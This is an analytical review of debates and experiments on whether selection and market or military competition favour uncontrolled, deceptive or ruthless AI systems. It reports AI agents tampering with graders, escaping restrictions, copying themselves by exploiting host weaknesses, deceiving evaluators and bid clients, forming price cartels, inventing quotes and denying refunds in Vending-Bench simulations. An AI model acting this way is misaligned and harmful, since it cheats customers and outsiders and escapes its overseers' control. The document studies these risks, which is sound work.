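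Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates the two scenarios with domestication and "going feral", so the two sides are using different words for much the same thing. Both kinds of evolution already exist in computers. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve the instructions given to language models through repeated variation and selection. In AutoML-Zero, short programs evolved from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. Humans set the tests in such projects. In Tierra, by contrast, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and nobody chooses between them. Tierra has produced parasites, parasites of parasites, deception and arms races, all inside a closed environment.

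The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think it brings AI closer to an ecosystem scenario because the agents also become better at modifying themselves. Boudry answers that humans chose the two coding benchmarks that largely decide which agents have successors. He is right about the selection, but the machine automates the variation, which engineers produce in ordinary AI development, and people could later automate the choice of tests too.

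How could AI pass from one scenario to the other? The essential condition is that systems copy themselves with inherited differences, outside human control. Müller and his co-authors see several routes to this:

- Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. No central breeder then exists, and different users select for different things.
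- Breeders of AI select for intelligence, which may itself weaken their control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, contrasts this with farm animals, which breeders selected for traits that did not help them escape.
- Imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

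Evasion can spread quickly among self-copying programs. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one program in 10,000 is hard to detect, and each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary programs but only half of the evasive ones. If the survivors multiply at the same rate between clean-ups, the evasive programs make up about 0.5% of the population after one clean-up, 20% after two and 93% after three. The example assumes that the programs are already multiplying on their own, so it better explains why an escape would be hard to reverse than how one would begin.

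Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also expect AI to evolve faster than living things do. An AI system could pass on skills it had learned, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit strong arms. It could also improve its successors by design instead of relying on lucky mutations. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming". On Boudry and Friederich's account, however, foresight and design make evolution less Darwinian. In a breeder scenario they would help people reach their goals sooner, including the goal of a docile system, so speed is most dangerous once people have lost control of the direction.

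An AI system could do harm without being smarter than people. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence. For this reason, the three authors think that whether AI can keep evolving may matter more than when it matches human intelligence.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry published a commentary in PNAS, condensed from the essay that compares AI with the sorcerer's apprentice and his brooms. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defended their warning on 2 July 2026 in *Reply to Boudry*, which runs to about a page. Boudry answered them in *What Does AI Want?*

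Boudry denies that the absence of a central breeder makes selection blind. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the breeds we know, often without a plan, and their differing tastes led to many kinds of dog. If some AI users select for addictive or aggressive systems, those people are breeding for traits they want. Boudry is right to call this breeding, but an aggressive system can still harm people if it was bred. His argument from variety is also limited, because breeders with different tastes can still want the same trait if it helps all of them to win.

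Boudry notes that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate must come either from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that writes code and uses other computers can apply the same skills to getting around a restriction, and the agents that tampered with their grader at OpenAI did so to score well. Selection for general competence can therefore weaken control even if no desire for power develops.

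Müller and colleagues add that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a fault appears once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it. Yet a system that performed ten million tasks a day would show the fault about ten times daily. Boudry grants that such testing carries risk but notes that dog breeders always worked this way. However, a faulty model may be running in millions of places at once, while a badly bred dog can bite only a few people.

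They disagree more sharply about deception. Müller and colleagues think it could give AI systems leverage over humans, which the systems could use to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with inherited variation. Boudry sees only the appearance of deception. He argues that language models learn from human writing, so they produce deceitful text where a human character would deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings is different, because its genes become more common if the trick works. Boudry argues that fooling people has no comparable effect on whether a deployed language model's traits spread.

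That may be true of a single deployed copy, but a model that fools its evaluators may be the one its developer releases and builds on, so successful deception can affect which lineage continues. Boudry replies that developers retrain models that deceive, and he cites Will Rinehart's observation that newer models score better on alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. Those scores are encouraging, but either better behaviour or better concealment would raise them.

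The strongest evidence in the July reply comes from two preprints on AI systems that copied themselves. In one, the systems did so without an explicit instruction, and in the other they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution, but argue that the abilities make a move to an ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry's second essay does not discuss the experiments. Copying alone is not enough for such a scenario. Most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, which makes them another of Godfrey-Smith's marginal cases. The AI copies would also have to differ, pass on their differences and survive for many generations despite people's efforts to remove them.

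Readers of Boudry's essay raised the attack on Hugging Face as a counterexample. The OpenAI agents did escape their restrictions, but OpenAI still decided which models would have successors, so the agents were still domesticated by the biologists' criterion.

Boudry nevertheless expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, through an accident or a malicious release. He predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, but parasites need their hosts to survive, and a feral AI system might not need people. He also suggests that docile AI systems could hunt the feral ones. He acknowledges in a footnote that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, an awkward exception. He answers that feral AI systems would have to contend with capable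 domesticated ones, whereas those animals had only themselves for defense. This answer is reasonable if the domesticated systems keep pace with the feral ones and remain loyal.

The April paper also asked whether AI was nearing a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues say he misread the comparison. They say they meant that people already knew before the pandemic how new diseases reach humans, and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anybody knew all the routes, and thinks regulation could have made a pandemic less likely but not ruled it out. On either reading, the analogy doesn't show how close AI is to an ecosystem scenario.

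Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that policy should address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry responds with cases in which caution did harm, such as the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots that COVID-19 itself caused more often. He accepts that a true catastrophe might deserve a special rule. The principle's restriction to cost-effective measures supports his side, because judging cost-effectiveness requires estimating a measure's cost and how much risk it would remove.

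Both sides distinguish breeding from uncontrolled evolution and regard the latter as dangerous, and neither claims that current AI systems are evolving in the wild. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He and the PNAS paper differ over how soon an ecosystem scenario could arise and whether people could survive one. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the question of timing is hard to settle partly because nobody has yet turned the distinction between breeding and uncontrolled evolution into measurable thresholds.

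### A model of when helpfulness survives

Both sides in the PNAS exchange argued without a formal model, so Tyler Cowen's 2023 demand for one also applies to them. His Marginal Revolution post also considers paying AI agents by results. An employer may be able to get the best possible result from a risk-neutral agent, meaning one that cares only about its average reward. A risk-averse agent would do less work than the employer wants, though still a fair amount in many cases. If agents did no work, people might stop investing in them, which would be a form of selection.

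Lo and Zhao's model of helpfulness as insurance meets much of Cowen's demand. It compares lineages, which are groups of AI instances, such as a family of models, that share an inherited policy. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. The main assumptions, in simplified notation, are as follows.

- In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance spends everything it earns on replication and leaves m successors. An aligned instance spends a fraction c on a service to humans and leaves m(1 − c).
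- With probability p, a shock such as a fault in shared weights or a power shortage hits the whole lineage. Each instance then leaves only a successors through the lineage's own powers of recovery.
- After a shock, humans restore each aligned instance with probability s and each self-directed one with probability 1 − s. A restored instance leaves h additional successors. The number s is the targeting accuracy, and at s = 0.5 humans do no better than a coin toss.
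- A share f of the lineage's instances behave in the aligned way, and later generations inherit this share.

Populations multiply from one cycle to the next, so a lineage that triples nine times and then falls to zero ends up with nothing. Selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, which penalises near-extinction heavily:

G(f) = p log[(1 − s)h + a + f(2s − 1)h] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

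The first term describes shocks and rises with f if humans target better than chance. The second describes normal cycles and falls with f, because service to humans uses up resources. The two effects balance at

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

except that f* cannot go below 0 or above 1. The first part, p/c, is the value of alignment as insurance. The second is the loss from human mistakes, which give self-directed instances some of the protection for nothing. The last is the loss from the lineage's ability to recover without people.

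Suppose shocks occur in 2% of cycles, alignment costs 10% of an instance's resources, and the lineage cannot recover alone. Perfect targeting then supports an aligned share of 20%. At 95% accuracy the share is about 15%, and at 90% it is about 8%. Below 85.5% it is zero. The general threshold is

s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + a/h) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

It depends strongly on the cost of alignment, as the values below show. They all assume shocks in 2% of cycles, and the first two results columns also assume that the lineage cannot recover by itself.

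| Cost of alignment (c) | Accuracy humans must exceed | Aligned share with perfect targeting | Value of a/h that ends alignment even with perfect targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 100% | 2.04 |
| 5% | 78% | 40% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 86% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 96% | 4% | 0.04 |

At a cost of 10%, selection stops favouring any help to humans once a lineage has about a fifth of humans' capacity to restore it. Nobody has measured these quantities for real AI systems, so the table shows what the argument depends on and is not a forecast.

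The outlook is much better if people also reward aligned systems in normal cycles. If the reward is a fraction B of the normal yield m, and people target it with the same accuracy s, selection favours complete alignment when (2s − 1)B is at least c. With c at 10% and B at 20%, an accuracy of 75% is enough. Payment for good service is probably more like this reward than like rescue after a disaster, which supports Cowen's view that people's preferences belong in any model.

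Lo and Zhao also show how the favourable conditions could disappear. If AI lineages can invest in their own recovery, selection switches from favouring alignment to favouring self-reliance once that investment protects them more than alignment does for the same resources, and the aligned share drops abruptly to zero. If the AI population grows while the amount of human help stays fixed, each system may get too little. Human judgement may also decline, because checking AI systems takes effort and people who never check share in the benefits. In the model, careful people die out over human generations of 25 to 30 years, but customers could stop checking much sooner for the same reason.

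Humans who breed AI systems need good judgement as well as power. If evaluators make mistakes, weak penalties don't discourage self-directed behaviour, and very strong ones can make evasion or feigned compliance more rewarding than actual compliance. Even successful control may have no lasting effect unless people keep rewarding good behaviour after it ends.

### Sycophancy and the people outside

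Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees with Boudry and Friederich and goes further. Living things must find food and avoid danger to survive, and natural selection has given them drives that help them do so. A language model produces answers for users, and its goals come from their prompts. It would simply stop if the electricity failed. Since users and developers select AI for usefulness, Heylighen expects it to become submissive and sycophantic, and he sees no reason to fear that it will want to dominate people.

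His argument weakens the idea that AI must acquire an animal's hunger for power. But he also describes the harm sycophancy can do, citing reports of users who became paranoid or psychotic, or killed themselves, after chatbots encouraged their unhealthy thoughts. These users were among the people the systems were supposed to please. People can reward things in a conversation that aren't good for them, so breeding AI for approval does not reliably protect even the people doing the breeding.

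People who have no say in the selection are in a weaker position. Suppose a factory owner chooses between two AI managers. One refuses to pollute a river, while the other pollutes it, cuts costs and always obeys the owner. If nobody downstream can make the owner pay for the damage, the second manager is more useful to him. The pollution is an externality, a cost that falls on others and is left out of the price of the factory's goods. An owner who selects for profit may then breed a system obedient to him and ruthless towards everyone else.

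Boudry and Friederich accept that an armed force could select the AI systems that kill most effectively. Those systems would be domesticated in the technical sense, and the two philosophers warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". Lo and Zhao's main model does not cover such an owner. It assumes that humans support aligned systems, defined as those that benefit humans in general, at least as often as self-directed ones. Someone who profits from harm to outsiders would support the wrong systems more often than chance.

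The domestication argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that competition will soon produce AI systems that pursue their own survival against their owners' wishes. It gives much less reason to doubt that systems will be ruthless towards outsiders, because that trait can spread whenever it serves the people who choose the systems. Whether a system obeys its owner still matters for the later steps of the argument about competition, since an owner can switch off an obedient system, although outsiders must first persuade or compel the owner to do so.

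## What market competition rewards in AI systems

Firms choose most of the AI systems now used in the economy, so what they look for in a system strongly influences which kinds spread. Other things being equal, a manager who doesn't want to cheat anybody would presumably choose a system that keeps to its side constraints. The selection argument depends on the assumption that competition either pushes the manager towards a ruthless system or hides the difference between the two kinds. There are economic reasons to expect this in some markets and the opposite in others. Since 2024, researchers have also tested how language models behave in simulated markets.

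### Why a reluctant firm might switch

Price competition is the simplest source of pressure to use ruthless AI systems. Suppose two firms sell the same service for $100, and each spends $95 to provide it with a scrupulous AI system. One firm switches to a system that saves $6 a sale by misusing people's private data, and it lowers its price to $94 while still making $5 a sale. The other firm can keep its price and lose customers, match the price and lose $1 a sale, or switch as well. If it switches, both firms make $5 a sale, as they did at the start, and the saving goes to customers at the expense of the people whose data the systems misuse. This can happen even if both managers wish the ruthless system did not exist.

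The pressure is strong here because the margin is thin. A firm that made $30 a sale could match the $94 price, keep its scruples and still make $24. We would therefore expect the most trouble in industries with many similar sellers and small profits, and the least where a firm has a patent or loyal customers.

A firm can have reason to drop human checks even without competitors. Suppose a reviewer costs $2 per task and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs the firm $500. If the AI system errs in 2% of tasks, a review saves $8 on average, four times what it costs. If a newer system errs in 0.2% of tasks, a review saves only 80 cents. Below an error rate of 0.5%, review costs more than it saves, and the firm has a financial reason to let the reviewers go.

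A firm that cuts its reviewers also loses information about errors. Its earlier error rate was low, but it was measured while people were checking and counted only the errors they recognised. A contract won with a false claim, for example, looks like a success. Spot checks are a cheap way to catch ordinary mistakes. A firm that handles 10,000 tasks a day and reviews 1% of them spends $200 a day instead of $20,000, and at an error rate of 0.2% it still catches an error about once a week. Spot checks work badly against rare, serious misconduct, because a single illegal deal among those 10,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of being reviewed.

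As managers come to trust a system, they may also give it broader goals. A system told to shorten delivery times by a day has only a few methods available, but one told to find new ways to make money can choose its own, and the owner can prohibit only methods that somebody has thought of. A system that stops to ask whether a new method is acceptable may lose a deal, so one that doesn't ask will probably make more money that quarter.

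A short trial can make such a system look better than it is. Suppose it earns a firm an extra $1 million in 95% of quarters, and in the other 5% it causes a scandal that costs $30 million. The system loses an average of $550,000 a quarter, yet a firm that tries it for a year has an 81% chance of seeing no scandal. For a small company, the system may be profitable even in the long run. A company worth $5 million would go bankrupt in a scandal and leave the rest of the loss to the people it harmed, so the company's owners would gain an average of $700,000 a quarter from the gamble.

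Harm to outsiders counts least in these calculations. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) observes that the public usually bears the cost of deceptive advertising and disinformation, while the organisations that deploy AI pay only if the law holds them liable. Suppose the error that costs the firm $500 costs other people a further $4,500. Counting everyone's losses, reviews are then worth paying for down to an error rate of 0.05%, but the firm stops paying for them at 0.5%. A manager who kept checking below that rate would cut into the firm's thin margin to protect people outside it.

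### Why scruples can pay

Repeat trade favours scrupulous systems, provided that customers can eventually tell when a system has cheated them. If a customer brings in $50 of profit a month and is likely to stay for 40 months, the relationship is worth $2,000. Cheating that customer out of $100 pays only if the chance of losing the relationship is below 5%. A seller has no such incentive to be honest with a tourist who will never return.

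Reliability also matters, because a firm that gives an AI agent access to its bank account needs to predict what the agent will do. An agent that deceives suppliers may also deceive the firm about its results. Even an unscrupulous firm therefore has some reason to buy an honest system, unless it can find one that is loyal to the firm and ruthless only towards others.

Liability can protect people who are not customers, if they can discover who harmed them and afford to sue. A firm that expected to pay for all the harm would keep its reviewers until the system's error rate fell to 0.05%. But if only one victim in ten succeeds, the firm expects to pay an average of $450 for each $4,500 harm, and its break-even error rate falls only from 0.5% to about 0.26%. Firms can also avoid liability when victims can't prove their case, so a firm may prefer a system that leaves no record of its reasons.

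Ruthlessness should thus do best where sales are one-off, buyers can't check what sellers tell them, and the harm falls on people outside the sale. Most experiments so far imitate markets with at least one of these features. They show what can happen, but are a poor guide to how often it would happen in an economy where many customers return and companies can be sued.

### Accuracy when nobody pays for it

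The experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to testing selection itself. It used populations of 20 agents, all running on the same large language model (LLM), Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

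Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token they wrote (tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and bill a model's output). An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. The experimenters then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a replacement agent. Agents had no information about the payment rule, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds.

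The neutral condition had no payments. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced them. The experimenters ran each condition ten times. The average results were as follows.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
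| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The two markets diverged because of their payment rules. To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the first market and write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. The average first-round agent met neither standard and would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds in either market.

The neutral condition matters because rewriting alone could change prompts in a consistent direction. In the Price equation, random removal makes the effect of differential adoption zero on average, so any steady trend must come from change between versions. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition, but the runs varied so much that the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests). Some of the improvement in the first market may therefore have come from rewriting. Final accuracy there was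 still significantly higher than in the neutral condition, but token use was not. The drop to 10% is clearer evidence of selection, because any consistent effect of rewriting seems to have been in the opposite direction.

Accuracy collapsed because language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, and writing cost money. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Prompts that discouraged writing out the steps were cheap to run, so they survived. By the end, agents in the token market had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

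This result shows that a trait with no market price can decay even if nobody plans it and no agent tries to cheat. Many side constraints have no market price either, and some, such as asking a customer for permission before spending money, use extra tokens or time. Competition on cost could erode those constraints in the same way. Competition can also favour a constraint. If customers pay for accuracy, and a habit of checking sources improves accuracy, the habit will spread even if nobody rewards it directly.

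The experiment does not show selection for ruthlessness, because the agents had no rules to break and nobody to hurt. Pilgrim and colleagues remark that cheap agents with useless answers resemble the selfish systems that Hendrycks predicted, but "shoddy work" would be a more ordinary description. Few real customers would keep paying for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten. As the experimenters suggest, the result would apply best to work that buyers can't or don't check. They also used only one model and one kind of task, and adjusted some settings in a pilot. Boudry could fairly call the selection careless domestication, since people wrote the payment rules.

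An older experiment gives a reason not to generalise from one model. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), whose work Pilgrim and colleagues summarise, had agents play a repeated donation game for ten generations. After each generation, the best-performing half survived and gave advice to the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 and declined with GPT-4o, so the same competitive rules did not produce the same behaviour in every population. The study had no neutral condition, so the changes may partly reflect how each model rewrites strategies rather than which strategies won.

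### Winning audiences and contracts

Deception is closer to ruthlessness than bad arithmetic is. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities who each chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the version most of the audience preferred. The other also taught it to predict what audience members thought of both versions.

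A separate model, GPT-4o, then looked for harmful content, and human evaluators validated its accuracy. The table gives the results of the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Model and task | Gain in wins | Harmful content measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
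| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in most cases even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description did not mention. Populist language also became somewhat more common in the campaign statements. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and contained less disinformation.

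The paper's abstract gives a more dramatic impression. Its figure of 188.6% more disinformation is correct for Qwen on social media, but it describes a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts and is by far the largest increase in the study. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two numbers come from different training methods.

Deception did not account for most of the success, either. Llama's misleading pitches increased by 0.3 percentage points while its wins rose by 5.9. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, the other 5.6 points must have come from something else, presumably better writing. Under the first training method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its sales hardly improved. Dishonesty seems to have been mostly a by-product of learning to please, much as wrong answers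 were a by-product of saving tokens. This is less worrying than if lying gave a competitive advantage, but a developer who watches only the sales figures would miss the dishonesty either way.

El and Zou tested part of the result with real people. Participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, when asked which description would make them more likely to buy a product. This confirms that the training improved persuasion outside the simulation. The study did not measure how buyers would react if a case advertised as silicone turned out to be something else, because nobody bought, used or returned anything.

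The largest effects come from a simulated contest for contracts. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, in 50 scenarios where two AI agents bid for a client's business. Each bidder had a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client and saw only the bidders' claims, while another instance of GPT-4o compared the claims with the profiles and recorded the false ones. After one session, a bidder reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions.

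With no instruction for or against deception, the six models won between 2% and 10% of bids before the rewriting and between 20% and 48% after it. The share of conversational turns containing deception also rose for every model, from a range of 36–64% to 48–78%. The selection argument would predict both increases.

It is harder to show that the bidders succeeded because they deceived more. They were already making at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before any adaptation. When the experimenters explicitly allowed GPT-5 to deceive, it did so in 78% of its turns and won 8% of bids. After adapting without that permission, it also deceived in 78% of its turns but won 48% of bids. The amount of deception cannot explain that difference, so GPT-5 may have learned to tell better lies or to write better bids in general.

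Ying and colleagues also steered some agents towards honesty, and with this guidance Gemini won every bid. They conclude that honest strategies can win but transfer poorly to unfamiliar scenarios. In nine such scenarios, Gemini and Qwen won every time with strategies developed under guidance to deceive, while Qwen won only 67% with one developed under guidance to be honest. Yet the honesty guidance did not clearly make agents honest, so the study compares two kinds of partly deceptive agent. Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session with this guidance, compared with fewer than four for agents that adapted without guidance.

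The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means one that rare alternatives cannot displace. A single round of rewriting is too short to test this. A test would need to introduce honest bidders into a deceptive population repeatedly and see whether they spread. The winner also never had to do the promised job, so the client could not learn from a broken promise or warn other clients. The paper acknowledges that the simulation may leave out the effects of long-term reputation, which an honest bidder would mainly rely on.

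### Sellers that stop competing

Sellers can sometimes earn more by not undercutting each other. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. In this area of research, the competitive price is usually the one at which no seller could earn more by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the products would charge.

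In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) studied what happens when an AI system also improves the sellers' instructions. Two agents each sold one product and saw the other's prices, but not its costs, sales or profits. After each set of simulated markets, another language model reviewed the records and revised a general strategy prompt that both sellers shared. Tian forbade this model to use the prompt for secret messages. Over three revisions, the prompts came to recommend keeping steady price differences between the two products and avoiding tied prices.

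The sellers were charging more than the competitive price from the start. The revisions improved their coordination but did not significantly change their total profit. Prices became steadier, profits became more even, and each seller's profit moved closer to its share under a monopoly (p = 0.03). The pattern also appeared in markets not used in the optimisation. The statistical evidence is modest, since Tian compared several rounds on two measures and reported only one comparison as significant. The shared prompt also made coordination easier, as if two rivals were taking advice from the same consultant. This could well happen if many firms buy pricing software from one supplier, but competitors are not usually in that situation.

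Collusion is less robust when the sellers differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) report that similar agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one agent put more weight on the long run than the other, and to 7% when one had more data. Adding sellers broke up the collusion, as did pitting language models against an older type of learning algorithm, but differences in model size did not. A newer closed-source model raised prices 57% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for the open model, so the results from one model may understate what its successors can do.

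Keppo and colleagues also told two patient agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, and prices fell to 29% below the competitive level. This is encouraging because the side constraint worked and the owner only had to write it down. But the owners would earn less than under ordinary competition, so they would have good reason to delete the instruction if nobody required it.

High prices alone do not prove ruthlessness as defined here. US competition law generally forbids agreements to fix prices, but usually permits a seller to watch a rival's prices and respond to them. Agents that reach high prices this way may harm customers without breaking any limit set by their owners or the law. There is also evidence of agents proposing illegal price-fixing deals, which is a stronger sign of ruthlessness.

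### The vending-machine tests

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, has built a simulation in which the agents operate vending machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an agent managing stock, prices and negotiations with suppliers for a simulated year, with its score averaged over five runs. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. This setting includes much of what the other experiments leave out, such as complaints, refunds and rivals that remember earlier events.

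In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in a simulation and raised the price of bottled water to $3. It directed competitors to expensive suppliers and, simulated months later, denied having done so. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that had run short. Andon Labs found deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.7 as well.

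Opus 4.8, released in May, behaved better than earlier models but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fewer price cartels and none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour seen in the earlier models. The lower earnings fit the selection argument, which predicts that a system with more scruples makes less money. They may also have another cause. A post on X listed by Backlist, citing the system card (the report Anthropic published with the model), points to Opus 4.8's lack of robustness against adversarial agents. A model that is easy to cheat can also earn less, but it could learn to defend itself without becoming dishonest.

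The misbehaviour returned in June with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices, and that it told a supplier about a cheaper offer that did not exist. It was the only model to start price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

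In a July contest between Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, Sol broke a pricing agreement that it had proposed. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol suggested that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. If the three had split 300 sales a day equally at $2.15, each would have made $65 a day. By charging a cent less, Sol could have taken all the sales and made up to $192 a day until the others reacted.

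TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes in negotiations and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. This fits the definition of ruthlessness better than anything in the other experiments, because the model identified a limit and then disregarded it for profit. TechFeed adds that Opus 5 went into the wholesale business without being instructed to and offered rivals discounts if they followed its retail prices, which an owner's list of forbidden tactics might not have covered.

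However, the number of broken truces is an odd measure of harm. Many of these truces were agreements to keep prices high, so customers benefited when an agent broke one. The ignored refund requests did hurt customers.

It is also unclear whether the worst-behaved system wins. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (April 2026) reported a claim by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman that GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an interest in the comparison, and a handful of contests between different models cannot isolate the effect of honesty. A better test would run one model many times against the same opponents, varying only the constraints on its conduct.

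Another difficulty is that the models may have treated the simulation as a game. A few days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 deceived less often than its other recent models. According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs responds that nobody has shown that AI models separate a benchmark from real business as reliably as people separate a video game from real life. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed driven mainly by interest in how their test's scorer worked, though this evidence came from an evaluation, not a market.

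Finally, the agent that earns the most in simulation may not be the one that firms and developers choose, since they may have other priorities. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 even though it earned less than its predecessor in this test. The company also advertised Opus 5's low deception rate, presumably because it expected customers to care. But those customers were choosing a system for their own use, and the people it might harm, such as a supplier who received an invented quote or a buyer who never got a refund, had no part in the choice.

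## What military competition rewards in AI systems

Most companies would prefer that their AI systems harm nobody, if only because harm is bad for business, but armed forces buy some systems in order to harm people. Repeat trade and liability restrain sellers in many markets, yet they do very little to protect an enemy in wartime. If competition favours ruthless AI systems anywhere, it probably does so among armed forces. However, armed forces also depend on obedience more than almost any company does, because a weapon that ignores orders endangers its owners.

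### Why human approval becomes a delay

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American military policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he traced the pressure to delegate decisions to machines back to air defence. Since at least the 1980s, some warships have had a mode that, once the crew switches it on, detects incoming missiles and shoots them down without further human approval. Crews need this mode because they may have too little time to decide. In an invented example, missiles flying at 300 metres a second are detected 24 kilometres away and will arrive in 80 seconds. If an officer takes 20 seconds to approve each shot, the ship can answer at most four missiles, so an enemy who knows this has a reason to fire five.

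Scharre expects such machine control to spread over several decades, until swarms of thousands of drones fight each other along a whole front. People would then be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general plan but not to intervene in the play. He calls the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to follow the "battlefield singularity". Machine control could offer better coordination as well as speed. Armies divide soldiers into squads, platoons and companies because no commander could give orders to 10,000 people one by one. A swarm could coordinate 10,000 drones directly, but it would lose much of that advantage if a person had to approve every move.

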